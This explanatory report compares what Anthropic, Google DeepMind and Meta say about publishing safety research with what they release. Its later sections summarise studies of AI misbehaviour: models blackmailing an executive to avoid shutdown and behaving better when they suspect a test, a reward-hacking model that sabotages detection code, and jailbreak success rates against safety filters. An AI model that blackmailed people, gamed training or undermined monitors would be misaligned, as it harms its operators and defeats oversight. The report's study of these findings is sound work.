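# What Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta say about publishing safety research, and what they release

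## What publishing safety research involves

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta build frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They also do safety research, which is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm or to find out how harmful they are. Much of this work needs access that only the developer has. A company that trains a large model can study its internal workings, retrain it and run it without the usual safeguards, while an academic with a paid account can do little of this. Public knowledge of how such models misbehave therefore depends a good deal on what a few companies choose to publish.

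Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta give different public accounts of how they choose what to publish. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) set out a rule of thumb of releasing safety work and generally withholding work that makes models more capable. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of safety research, but its internal paper review has reportedly become stricter and now delays some papers. Meta's research laboratory, FAIR, has a tradition of open science. Meta has also let anyone download many of its models, which is a different kind of openness from publishing research.

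### The three organisations

In 2021, seven people, most of them from OpenAI, founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, defines that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Trading began on 19 November 2026, after what CBS News, in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), described as the largest public offering in history. The new shareholders have almost no control, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board and one special share belonging to the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything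 else. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists Amazon and Google among the holders of Anthropic's non-voting stock, so Google part-owns a competitor of its own AI laboratory.

Google DeepMind began as DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. Google already had a leading AI research group of its own, Google Brain. In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, it merged the two into Google DeepMind under Hassabis. The merged unit does basic research and also builds Gemini, Google's main commercial model. In August 2026 Hassabis became chair and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over from him, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a message to employees (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Kavukcuoglu oversees frontier research, Gemini's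 development and the Gemini app, so one executive is responsible for the research and for the product that a published paper might help a rival match.

Facebook set up FAIR in 2013 under the computer scientist Yann LeCun. The name stood for Facebook AI Research until the company became Meta in 2021, and now stands for Fundamental AI Research. Meta is a listed company, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the votes. In June 2025 Zuckerberg, reportedly unhappy with the company's Llama 4 model, created Meta Superintelligence Labs, hired Alexandr Wang from the data company Scale AI to run it, and put FAIR inside it. That August, Meta reorganised the division into four groups. TBD Lab builds the large language models, FAIR does research, and the other two handle products and infrastructure. LeCun left in November 2025. Evidence about FAIR's habits may therefore not apply to the people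 who now build Meta's main models.

### What a developer can release

A developer has more to give away than papers, and each kind of release suits different people.

| Release | What it contains | Who can use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paper | A method, the experiments and the results | Researchers anywhere, though repeating the experiments may take a model that only the developer has |
| Blog post | Early or small findings, plans, opinions | The widest readership, often with too little detail to repeat the work |
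| Code and tools | Software that runs a test or an analysis | Engineers and researchers, including those at rival companies |
| Dataset | Test questions, conversations, human ratings | Anyone training or testing a model of their own |
| Model card or system card | A report on one model, usually with its safety test results | Customers, regulators, journalists, other developers |
| Weights | The numbers a model learned in training | Anyone with the hardware to run the model, who can then also modify it |

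One team's output can cover much of this table. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe two years of work by Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Alignment is the part of safety concerned with whether systems pursue what people intend.) The team released papers, planning documents and Gemma Scope 2, a toolkit for interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. It also contributed to a safety report on the Gemini 3 Pro model. They say the team has done a lot of experimental work on debate that it has not published yet, and that most of its contribution to safeguards is also unpublished. Debate is a technique in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can reward the better answer.

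One release can depend on another. Outsiders can use Gemma Scope 2 because Google lets anyone download the weights of Gemma 3, the model it was built for. A similar toolkit for Gemini would be of little use to people without access to Gemini's weights. Anthropic argued in 2023 that ordinary customer access is too limited for interpretability research or for experiments that retrain a model. It was partly justifying its own decision to build large models, but the technical point holds for any model with private weights. Releasing weights does not, however, reveal what the developer learned about the model's dangers.

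Developers also have many options between publishing and staying silent. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review written for AI laboratories by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, points out that a developer can share with the public, applicants it has screened, outside safety researchers, or a single named person. A developer can also choose its timing, for example by releasing weaker versions of a model before stronger ones, or let people use a model while restricting what they can do with it. A count of public papers will miss whatever a company shares privately, which probably includes some of the most sensitive safety findings.

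### Safety research and capabilities research

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems better at tasks in general, or cheaper to train and run, for example by developing a faster training algorithm. Testing whether a model will lie to its operators, by contrast, is clearly safety research. Anthropic makes much the same distinction, and divides safety research into building methods and testing them.

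The best-known hard case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In the usual version, raters see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Engineers use those marks to train a second model, the reward model, which scores new answers by predicting what raters would prefer. They then adjust the original model over many rounds so that its answers score higher. If the raters prefer honest answers and mark down instructions for making a poison, the model tends to become more honest and to refuse dangerous requests more often. But raters also like answers that are clear and do what the user asked, so the same training also makes the model a much better product.

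Anthropic acknowledged that people in the field dispute whether RLHF "really" was safety research, and argued that it was. Its reasons were that later safety methods built on RLHF, that more honest models can help with alignment research, and that other developers have a reason to invest in alignment work if it makes models more valuable. These are decent arguments that RLHF helped safety, but they don't show how much publishing it also sped up everyone's products. A company that wants to release safety work without speeding up capabilities needs some estimate of that effect.

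One difficulty is that both definitions depend on what the work is meant to do, which outsiders can't observe. Safety work can also look like capabilities work. For example, Google DeepMind's safety team worked with the research group Epoch AI on a way to put many different AI benchmarks on a common scale. Shah and Farquhar say the main motive was to detect any acceleration in AI progress. Measuring a model's capabilities does not improve them, although a good measure can help engineers who are trying to improve them.

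### Reasons to publish

Wasil and colleagues list the usual scientific benefits of openness: information reaches more people, other researchers catch mistakes, results become easier to reproduce, and the field moves faster. Outside checking matters more than usual in safety research because a company that reports its safety method works is evaluating its own product. Adoption also matters, since developers can't use a safety method they have never heard of. Competitors have adopted each other's tools. For example, Google DeepMind's team built Gram, an automated system that tests whether a model is inclined to sabotage, on top of Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic had released.

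Anthropic also gave a reason for publishing that is specific to safety research. The company wrote that if it turned out nobody could make very powerful AI safe, its role would be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent dangerous systems from being built. To do that, it would have to share the evidence outside the company.

Publishing also helps a laboratory hire, because researchers want credit for their work and something to show their next employer. Wasil and colleagues add that papers can bring in investment. A record of safety papers probably helps with customers and regulators too. These benefits also give companies a reason to publish flattering results first, and all three are likely to do this to some extent.

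### Reasons to withhold

Publishing a method helps rival developers. Wasil and colleagues give the example of the Chinchilla paper, in which DeepMind researchers showed in 2022 how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more training data. The paper may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models. The review is concerned more about racing than about lost profit, because each developer feels more pressure to cut corners on safety when there are more developers near the front. Even if 90% of developers are careful, the remaining 10% may be the most likely to deploy something dangerous, and open publication helps them too.

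This argument assumes, as the review concedes, that the leading companies are fairly responsible. It also applies much better to capabilities research than to safety research, because a careless developer who copies a safety method usually ends up with a slightly safer model. The argument is stronger for methods such as RLHF, which also give that developer a better product.

Attackers are a more direct problem for safety work. They can read a paper on how a company's filters recognise requests for help with a weapon and learn what to avoid typing. That may be why Google DeepMind's team publishes so little of its work on safeguards, though Shah and Farquhar give no reason. Wasil and colleagues add that disclosure is irreversible, whereas a company can always release a withheld finding later. This favours waiting when the risk is unclear. Applied strictly, this argument would almost always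 favour waiting, so a sensible rule must also consider the harm from delay if other developers are making a mistake they could have learned about from the paper.

Companies also hold back research to avoid embarrassment or save staff time, though they have less reason to say so publicly. A finding that a company's own model deceives users is bad publicity and could come up in a lawsuit. Publishing also takes time, since a result that is good enough to act on internally may need weeks of extra experiments before it is good enough for a paper. Shah and Farquhar say their team now focuses more on getting its work into production, which could reduce the number of papers even if nobody decided to be more secretive. Outsiders usually can't tell which of these reasons kept a particular paper from being published.

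### Philosophy, policy and commitment

A publication philosophy is a developer's public account of what research it shares, what it withholds and why. Outsiders can use it to judge what to expect, but the developer can depart from it or replace it.

An internal policy is a more specific set of rules that employees have to follow, such as who must approve a paper and how long it must wait before publication. It can be stricter or looser than the company's philosophy suggests. Outsiders often learn about these rules only when current or former staff talk. Wasil and colleagues recommend three things such a policy might include: a review board with members from the safety and security teams, a questionnaire about catastrophic risks to complete before any release, and a private, time-stamped store for findings.

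A binding commitment is one that somebody outside the company can enforce through a court, a regulator or a contract. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, recalls that Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, though the words were not legally binding. Anthropic's duties as a public benefit corporation have legal force, but they require it to balance interests, and experts told Ortutay that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Its directors could plausibly defend publishing a given safety paper as a service to humanity, or withholding it on the ground that it would help attackers.

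### Five questions for each developer

The same five questions can be put to each company's account of its publishing:

1. **What does it cover?** A statement about "research" may or may not include model reports, code or weights.
2. **What is the default?** Papers may go out unless somebody objects, or stay in unless somebody approves.
3. **What are the exceptions?** A default with broad exceptions can amount to no rule at all.
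4. **Who decides?** A safety team, a product executive and a lawyer will weigh the same paper differently.
5. **What reason does the developer give?** A stated reason allows a check, because a company that withholds work for fear of misuse should not be withholding harmless work.

In a 2023 statement on capabilities research, Anthropic said it generally does not publish work that makes models better overall or more efficient, because it does not wish to speed up progress in capabilities. The word "generally" implies exceptions, but Anthropic did not list them there or say who decides.

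## Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety

The rule about capabilities research comes from *Core views on AI safety*, a long strategy statement that Anthropic published on 8 March 2023. The company was about two years old and had only recently begun letting outsiders use Claude. Most of the document is about why AI might become dangerous and which research might help. It discusses publishing in only a few scattered sentences.

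Anthropic expected AI to improve quickly, which gave it reason to worry about papers that help everyone develop AI faster. It guessed that the computation used to train the largest models might grow about a thousandfold in five years, and it put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%. It said it might prefer slower progress but had to prepare for what it expected.

### Three categories of research

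Anthropic sorted its research into three categories by what the work is for.

| Category | Aim | Some of Anthropic's examples | Position on publishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | Make models better at any sort of task | More efficient language models, better reinforcement learning algorithms | Anthropic generally does not publish it |
| Alignment capabilities | Find training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless | RLHF, Constitutional AI, debate | No rule |
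| Alignment science | Find out whether models are really aligned and how well the methods work | Interpretability, tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data | No rule |

"Core Views on AI Safety" contains a publishing rule only for capabilities research. On safety, Anthropic wrote that its motto had been "show, don't tell" and that it had focused on releasing "a steady stream of safety-oriented research" of broad value to the AI community. Anthropic was describing what it had been doing and did not promise to publish all, or even most, of its safety work. A company could keep half its safety papers private and still produce a steady stream.

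Anthropic also said it tries to be careful about demonstrating advanced capabilities, even when it publishes nothing about how they work. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

### The argument behind the rule

Anthropic did not set out a formal argument for publishing safety work and withholding capabilities work. Its position seems to rest on four premises:

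1. Safety research needs frontier models.
2. Safety findings are valuable to everyone, including competitors.
3. Capabilities findings speed up a race between developers.
4. A company can separate safety findings from capabilities findings well enough to treat them differently.

Anthropic has capabilities research to withhold because it believes safety research needs frontier models. It argued that some serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level, that methods such as debate do not work on small models, and that researchers need to see how a safety method changes as models grow. It added that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

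When Anthropic posted a summary of the document on an online forum, one reader drew the opposite conclusion. The reader cited research in which models went from almost no correct answers on three-digit addition to about 80% after a slight increase in size. If abilities can appear that suddenly, a company that builds bigger models to study them may unexpectedly build a dangerous one. The reader wanted Anthropic to stop scaling and first work out what anyone could have predicted about GPT-4 from GPT-3. An Anthropic employee replied that even abrupt changes tend to take place over roughly tenfold increases in computation. The company therefore expected some continuity, but the employee would not rule out a more sudden jump.

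I think only some safety research needs frontier models. Anthropic itself planned to train traits such as deception into small models too weak to do harm, and to study them there. A stronger version of the objection is that safety researchers need access to frontier models, but not every safety-minded company has to build its own. Anthropic replies to this by pointing to the limits of customer access.

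### Whether other developers would use the work

In *Anthropic*, a page of notes last updated in April 2023, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak asked whether other laboratories would take any notice of published safety work, and why they would. He also complained that Anthropic had not discussed anyone's incentives, although its founders, funders and staff would all face pressure to speed up. Other laboratories face the same pressure, so they have little reason to adopt a method that makes their models slower or more expensive.

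In its defence of RLHF, Anthropic argued that commercial value gives developers a reason to invest in alignment. This partly explains why a rival would adopt alignment methods. But the company also said that some methods might be inefficient, or become useful only with more capable models, and a rival would need some other reason to adopt those.

Anthropic gave a fuller answer in its *Risk Report* (February 2026), where it described "exporting" safety practices. It tries a practice inside its own business, brings down the cost, and hopes that competitors will copy it and that policymakers will see it as practical enough to require. Anthropic listed three methods that it said are now widely used: Constitutional AI, the Petri auditing tool, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret more easily. It gave no usage figures, though Google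 DeepMind built Gram on Petri, which is good evidence for Petri's wide use.

On its *Public Benefit Report* page, Anthropic says it also wants developers everywhere to follow safe practices that industry norms sustain and regulation enforces. Anthropic thereby concedes part of Matuschak's point. Publication can spread methods that take few resources or improve the product, but methods that take many resources will probably need a law or a strong norm behind them.

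### Whether withholding papers slows the race

Deploying a model, like publishing a paper, can speed up competitors. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Anthropic posted the full text, a reader asked why the company was deploying Claude publicly, since this seemed likely only to intensify an arms race. If the purpose was to pay for safety research, the reader thought Anthropic should say so. In the discussion of Anthropic's summary, another reader speculated, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT partly because someone there saw or heard about a demonstration of Claude. Others gave Anthropic credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, when doing so would have brought it attention and investment.

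By February 2026 Anthropic accepted much of the general criticism. It said that building powerful models could help other developers in several ways:

- They could train their own models on Claude's outputs, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic forbids and tries to prevent.
- They could obtain leaked intellectual property, or work out how to improve their models by studying Anthropic's.
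- Anthropic's commercial success could draw more investment into AI, and its demand for computing could lead suppliers to build more.

None of these requires Anthropic to publish a paper, so the rule on capabilities research prevents only part, perhaps a small part, of the acceleration the company causes. The rule still has some effect, because a product shows rivals that a result is possible, while a detailed paper also saves them the work of finding out how to get it.

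Anthropic has become less definite since 2023 about whether faster AI progress is bad. In the 2026 report it wrote that it isn't obvious whether acceleration raises or lowers risk overall. Acceleration leaves less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous, and less time for governments to regulate. But the company argued that speed might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Advanced AI might also arrive before hardware is as plentiful as it could be, and while developers still use training methods that are less likely to produce dangerous goals.

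These arguments weaken the original reason for the rule but do not remove it, since Anthropic still called acceleration a meaningful caveat to its conclusion that risks were low. A company may also have commercial reasons for the same secrecy. Anthropic redacted part of the report to protect its intellectual property, a reason *Core views* does not mention.

### RLHF and Constitutional AI as test cases

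Safety and capabilities are hardest to separate in work on training methods. In Constitutional AI, engineers write a list of principles, and a model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit them. An AI system then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, which replaces much of the human rating in RLHF. The resulting model should be less harmful, and the developer needs fewer human raters.

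Anthropic classed RLHF and Constitutional AI as alignment capabilities and acknowledged that such techniques are often economically valuable. In the same document, it gave Constitutional AI as an early example of AI speeding up AI research, because the method reduces dependence on human feedback. It also listed better reinforcement learning algorithms under capabilities, although RLHF is a form of reinforcement learning. If an Anthropic team found a cheaper and more stable way to run RLHF, the company would probably publish it as alignment research but generally would not publish it as capabilities research, even though a competitor would gain the same thing from reading it.

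RLHF and AI feedback produced much of what made Claude both safer and more useful, and Anthropic kept the model private in 2022. A forum reader concluded that the company had in effect withheld alignment work for fear of its side effects. This is slightly unfair, since keeping a model private is different from keeping a method private. But the decision does suggest that Anthropic saw the overlap between making a model safer and making it more useful.

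The same reader argued that interpretability can help capabilities too. Stanford researchers had just published Hyena, a model design meant to handle much longer texts with less computation, and credited interpretability research with inspiring it. Interpretability belongs to alignment science, which looks like the safest category to publish, so this example is a problem for separating alignment science from capabilities research.

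An Anthropic employee replied that the company does not consider any research area automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of acceleration, and has a formal review procedure for difficult cases. The employee declined to discuss in detail what the company regards as safe to publish, saying that would not be responsible.

Outsiders learn more about the company's practice from this reply than from *Core views*. The reply also answers the objection fairly well, because Anthropic doesn't need a clean line between two fields if it judges each paper by its likely effects. But outsiders can't predict from a paper's subject whether it will be published, and they can't check the company's judgement without knowing the criteria. The categories are still a decent guide to a paper's likely effects at the extremes, since a test for deception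 is unlikely to help a rival much and a more efficient training algorithm is unlikely to make anyone safer. They help very little in judging work on methods like RLHF.

### What publishing is for in each scenario

Anthropic described three scenarios for how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe, because it did not claim to know the answer. A published safety paper would serve a different purpose in each scenario.

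In the optimistic scenario, methods such as RLHF and Constitutional AI are already largely sufficient for alignment. Catastrophic failures are then unlikely whatever Anthropic does, and new alignment papers mainly speed up the development of useful systems. Research on misuse, automation and shifts in international power becomes relatively more important.

In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic's main contribution would be to identify risks and "find and propagate" safe ways to train powerful systems. The case for publishing methods is strongest here, because a method that works protects people only if other developers use it too.

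In the pessimistic scenario, safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. Anthropic said it would then sound the alarm, and to do so it would need evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe, so the findings that matter are those showing where these techniques fail. In a slightly less hopeless case, the world might halt AI progress while researchers kept working on safety.

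The readers would also change. Engineers need enough detail to copy a method, while a government deciding whether to stop AI development needs evidence that outsiders can check. A paper reporting that a safety method works could do harm by making people confident in a method that later fails. Anthropic warned that the worst scenarios might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, and said it should act as though it might be in a bad scenario until it has sufficient evidence otherwise. If the company means this, it should publish failed safety methods as readily as successful ones, and do so before any crisis. *Core views* contains no such rule, sets no threshold for sounding the alarm, and does not say who would decide.

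In the forum discussion, an Anthropic employee said that opinions inside the company varied widely but averaged out to roughly equal weight on each possibility. The employee called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying". Even so, the company's research leaned towards easier cases, where the employee thought extra work might, for example, raise the chance of a good outcome from 20% to 30%. The first goals for the pessimistic scenario were to recognise it and to gather evidence that could persuade the world. One proposed experiment was to deliberately supervise a model weakly, see whether it becomes misaligned, and then study how the result changes with stronger supervision and more capable models.

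One reader objected that building ever larger models looks acceptable in the optimistic scenario but reckless in the pessimistic one, and that a company that considers such a wide range of scenarios can always cite whichever suits its plans. Matuschak quoted a critic from the nonprofit Lightcone, who thought the plan amounted to trusting Anthropic's leaders to be more careful than everybody else. The public must also largely trust those leaders to fulfil their duty to publish bad news, since the evidence would damage the company's business.

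Anthropic has since issued public warnings, though not the one it described for the pessimistic scenario. Its *Frontier Red Team* page describes the team's mission as producing evidence of emerging risks and prototyping defences. In 2026 the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, warned that AI was already speeding up AI development and that models might eventually design their own successors with little human input. It argued that the world should keep the option to slow or pause frontier development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, agreed with the warning but thought the company had understated the risks and the difficulty of controlling them. The Institute's warning concerned the pace of development and a possible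 loss of control, and did not amount to evidence that safety techniques cannot work.

### Later statements

Anthropic still has *Core views* on its website and does not appear to have withdrawn the rule on capabilities research. Its closest restatement on safety is in the February 2026 report, where Anthropic says much of its technical safety research aims at scientific understanding and longer-term risks. It says it publishes "the majority" of this research, which could mean 55% or 95%. This is more specific than a steady stream, but narrower, because it leaves out work on immediate, practical safeguards, some of which Anthropic also publishes.

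The 2023 categories have partly survived. Anthropic's *Alignment* page divides the work into alignment training and evaluation and oversight, which is close to the old split between alignment capabilities and alignment science. Its *Research* page lists seven areas with 232 posts in total, and none is called capabilities. That fits the rule, although one area is engineering, and the headings don't show what the company left out. The team that researches how AI affects people goes further, writing on Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, "We publish what we learn."

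Anthropic also says on its policy page that governments should require AI companies to publish evaluations of catastrophic risk and summaries of their safety tests. Such a law would still let companies decide whether to publish most of their research papers.

Anthropic now gives another reason for staying at the frontier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October reply to critics by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Amodei wrote that the strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises the industry's standard by showing that responsible development is possible. He said this works far better when the company is at the frontier. *Core views* had put more weight on what researchers can learn from frontier models. If influence depends on being at the frontier, Anthropic also has a reason to hide its capabilities research to avoid being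 overtaken, and not only to slow the field.

Anthropic has held back models again. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company had no plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, its strongest at the time, but was not slowing development broadly. Mowshowitz (2026) guessed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the model might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to accelerate others. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. These decisions resemble the company's decision to hold back Claude in 2022, but they affect access to models, not what research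 the company publishes.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes between a company that puts safety ahead of its own speed and a field that agrees on ways to prevent a race to the bottom. The capabilities rule fits neither well, because under it one company withholds research in the hope of slowing everyone while continuing its own development.

### Answers to the five questions

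| Question | *Core views*, 2023 | Later statements by Anthropic or its staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What does it cover? | Research, plus a remark about demonstrating capabilities; no rule for code, weights or model reports | A separate call for laws on publishing risk evaluations and test summaries |
| What is the default? | Withhold capabilities research; no stated default for safety research | Publish most longer-term technical safety research |
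| What are the exceptions? | "Generally" leaves room for some, with no list | Any area can contain work that is unsafe to publish |
| Who decides? | No answer | A formal review handles difficult cases; the employee did not say who sits on it |
| What is the reason? | To avoid speeding up capabilities progress | Doubt about whether speed raises risk overall; intellectual property, for parts of one report |

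## Anthropic's research releases since 2023

Since *Core views*, Anthropic has published a lot of safety research, some of it embarrassing to the company. Outsiders can repeat some of the experiments with a paid account or a model whose weights are public, but others need training data or internal access that only Anthropic has.

### Interpretability on borrowed weights

In March 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team published *Circuit Tracing* and a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The team wanted to see the steps a model takes to reach an answer. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated computations, so the researchers trained a more readable network to stand in for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. This network represents the model's activity as "features", many of which match a recognisable idea,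 such as Texas. For each prompt the researchers drew a graph of which features influenced which others. They then changed features inside the real model to see whether its answer changed as the graph predicted.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025) traces the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to produce an answer. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. It answered Sacramento after researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones. The model also sometimes made up its working. Given a calculation it could not do and a user's suggested answer, it reasoned backwards from that answer to find steps leading to it. The researchers said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

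Repeating this on Claude requires its weights. In May 2025 Anthropic released code that applies the method to models anyone can download, initially including Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.2. Outsiders can test the method because Anthropic's competitors released their models' weights, but they cannot check the findings about Claude themselves.

### The blackmail study

*Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, is much easier to check. The researchers tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and is having an affair. Nobody tells the model to use this information. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok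 3 Beta each did so in 80%.

The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and they said they had seen no such behaviour in real use. In another version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in under 7% of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test. Laboratory experiments of this kind are less reliable if models behave better when they suspect a test.

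Anthropic released the code, and the experiment needs only ordinary access to each model, so anyone can rerun it while the developers keep those models available. Anthropic's best model at the time tied for the worst score, which counts against the suspicion that the company publishes only good news. Testing 15 other models did make the result less damaging to Anthropic, because the finding then applied to the industry and not just to Claude. Outsiders still can't tell how many equally unflattering results Anthropic has not published.

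### Petri and its reuse at Google DeepMind

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that automates most of the work of writing such scenarios, which takes a long time by hand. A researcher writes a short description of a situation to explore. An AI "auditor" fills in the details, plays the user, and invents the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. It can also go back and try a different approach. A second AI, the judge, then scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception or flattery.

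Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 instructions. Some models tried to report their employer for wrongdoing even when the scenario made clear that the conduct was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the sea. This suggests that they were partly reacting to narrative patterns rather than to any harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, ranked as the least risky, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Outsiders can check this result, which would normally be weak evidence because Anthropic was testing its own model with its own tool. They can rerun the test, replace the judge or write their own instructions without Claude's weights.

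Google DeepMind's safety team used Petri as the starting point for Gram. Shah and Farquhar describe three changes:

- Gram looks only at a model's inclination to sabotage, where Petri looks for many kinds of bad behaviour.
- The team made the simulated situations more realistic, so that the results are a better basis for decisions.
- Gram includes automated forensics, which try to isolate the root cause when a model misbehaves.

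Investigating why a model behaved as it did matters because an alarming transcript can have a mundane explanation. For example, the same team traced a model's apparent self-preservation to ambiguous instructions.

Google DeepMind did not need Anthropic's permission or its model to build Gram, and could inspect Petri's code before relying on it. Petri was also easy to adopt because an auditing tool does not make Gemini slower or more expensive to run. It is less clear that adopting Petri makes anyone much safer, since a model that is good at deceiving people might behave well throughout an audit. Shah and Farquhar call automated auditing very tractable but doubt that it matters for existential safety, meaning the prevention of disasters that threaten all of humanity.

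### Training methods and safeguards

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task, for example by making a program exit early so that its tests appear to pass. The researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's training process, choosing tasks that they knew a model could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in ways it had not been trained to. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

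One surprisingly easy remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model kept cheating, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. A likely explanation is that a model with permission learns only how to cheat, without learning the more general lesson about itself that it would from breaking a rule.

This is close to the ideal case for Anthropic's publishing policy. A rival can copy the remedy by adding a sentence or two to its training prompts, which makes its model better behaved but not more capable. But outsiders cannot rerun the main experiment, because it used Anthropic's model and private training tasks. They can only try the same idea on open-weight models with their own tasks.

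Anthropic has also published work on safeguards, although such papers could help attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers*, from early 2025, describes separate AI filters that screen requests and answers. Engineers write a list of permitted and forbidden content, have a language model generate many examples of each, and train the filters on those. In an automated test, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to get round Claude's restrictions from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by about 24%. Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system and reported that four participants had passed all eight levels within a week, one of them with a single technique that worked on every level.

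A 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, takes much less compute to run, partly because it uses Claude's internal activity. Another developer could build something similar from the two papers, but Anthropic hasn't published the trained filters, so others can only test how well they protect Claude by attacking them from the outside. Even so, Anthropic has released more about these filters than Google DeepMind's safety team has about most of its work on safeguards.

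### What Anthropic keeps back

The papers describe methods and results but include little about how Anthropic trains its strongest models, which is consistent with the 2023 rule on capabilities research. Anthropic has since applied the same reasoning to what Claude will do for customers. It restricted Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, on tasks involving frontier AI development. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), the company feared helping other developers build powerful systems without comparable safeguards. Such a restriction could also hinder outside safety researchers, whose experiments often involve training models.

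Anthropic staff know more than they can say publicly. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026), who had a junior job there in 2022 and 2023, chose stories that would not go against the spirit of the confidentiality agreements he had signed. He wrote that Anthropic now has "many silos and secrets" and that he had very little idea what was happening there overall. Someone who has only read the company's research page would know even less.

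Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, wrote in the foreword to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that the company owes the public "an honest accounting" of its work. A useful accounting of its research would include how many safety papers the internal review stopped or delayed that year, and the general reasons. Anthropic could give those numbers without revealing any paper's contents.

### A theorem from an unreleased model

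Anthropic expressed caution in *Core views* about demonstrating capabilities, but in the autumn of 2026 it made several such demonstrations with unreleased models.

On 27 October Anthropic posted *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). 3-SAT is a standard logic problem that asks whether any choice of true or false values for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ combinations, so trying every one quickly becomes impractical as $n$ grows. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many results in computer science assumed, held that any algorithm would need at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed number $c$ above zero. Anthropic's algorithm runs in $2^{o(n)}$ steps, meaning that the exponent divided by $n$ approaches zero as $n$ grows, so the hypothesis is false. The algorithm can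 also count the solutions.

An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens, or very roughly ten million words. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The paper's page labels the text as primarily AI-generated and says that humans understand "some parts" of it. The proof is nevertheless easier to check than most of Anthropic's safety research, because Claude's argument exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Anyone can therefore confirm that the theorem is true, although nobody outside Anthropic can study the model that proved it.

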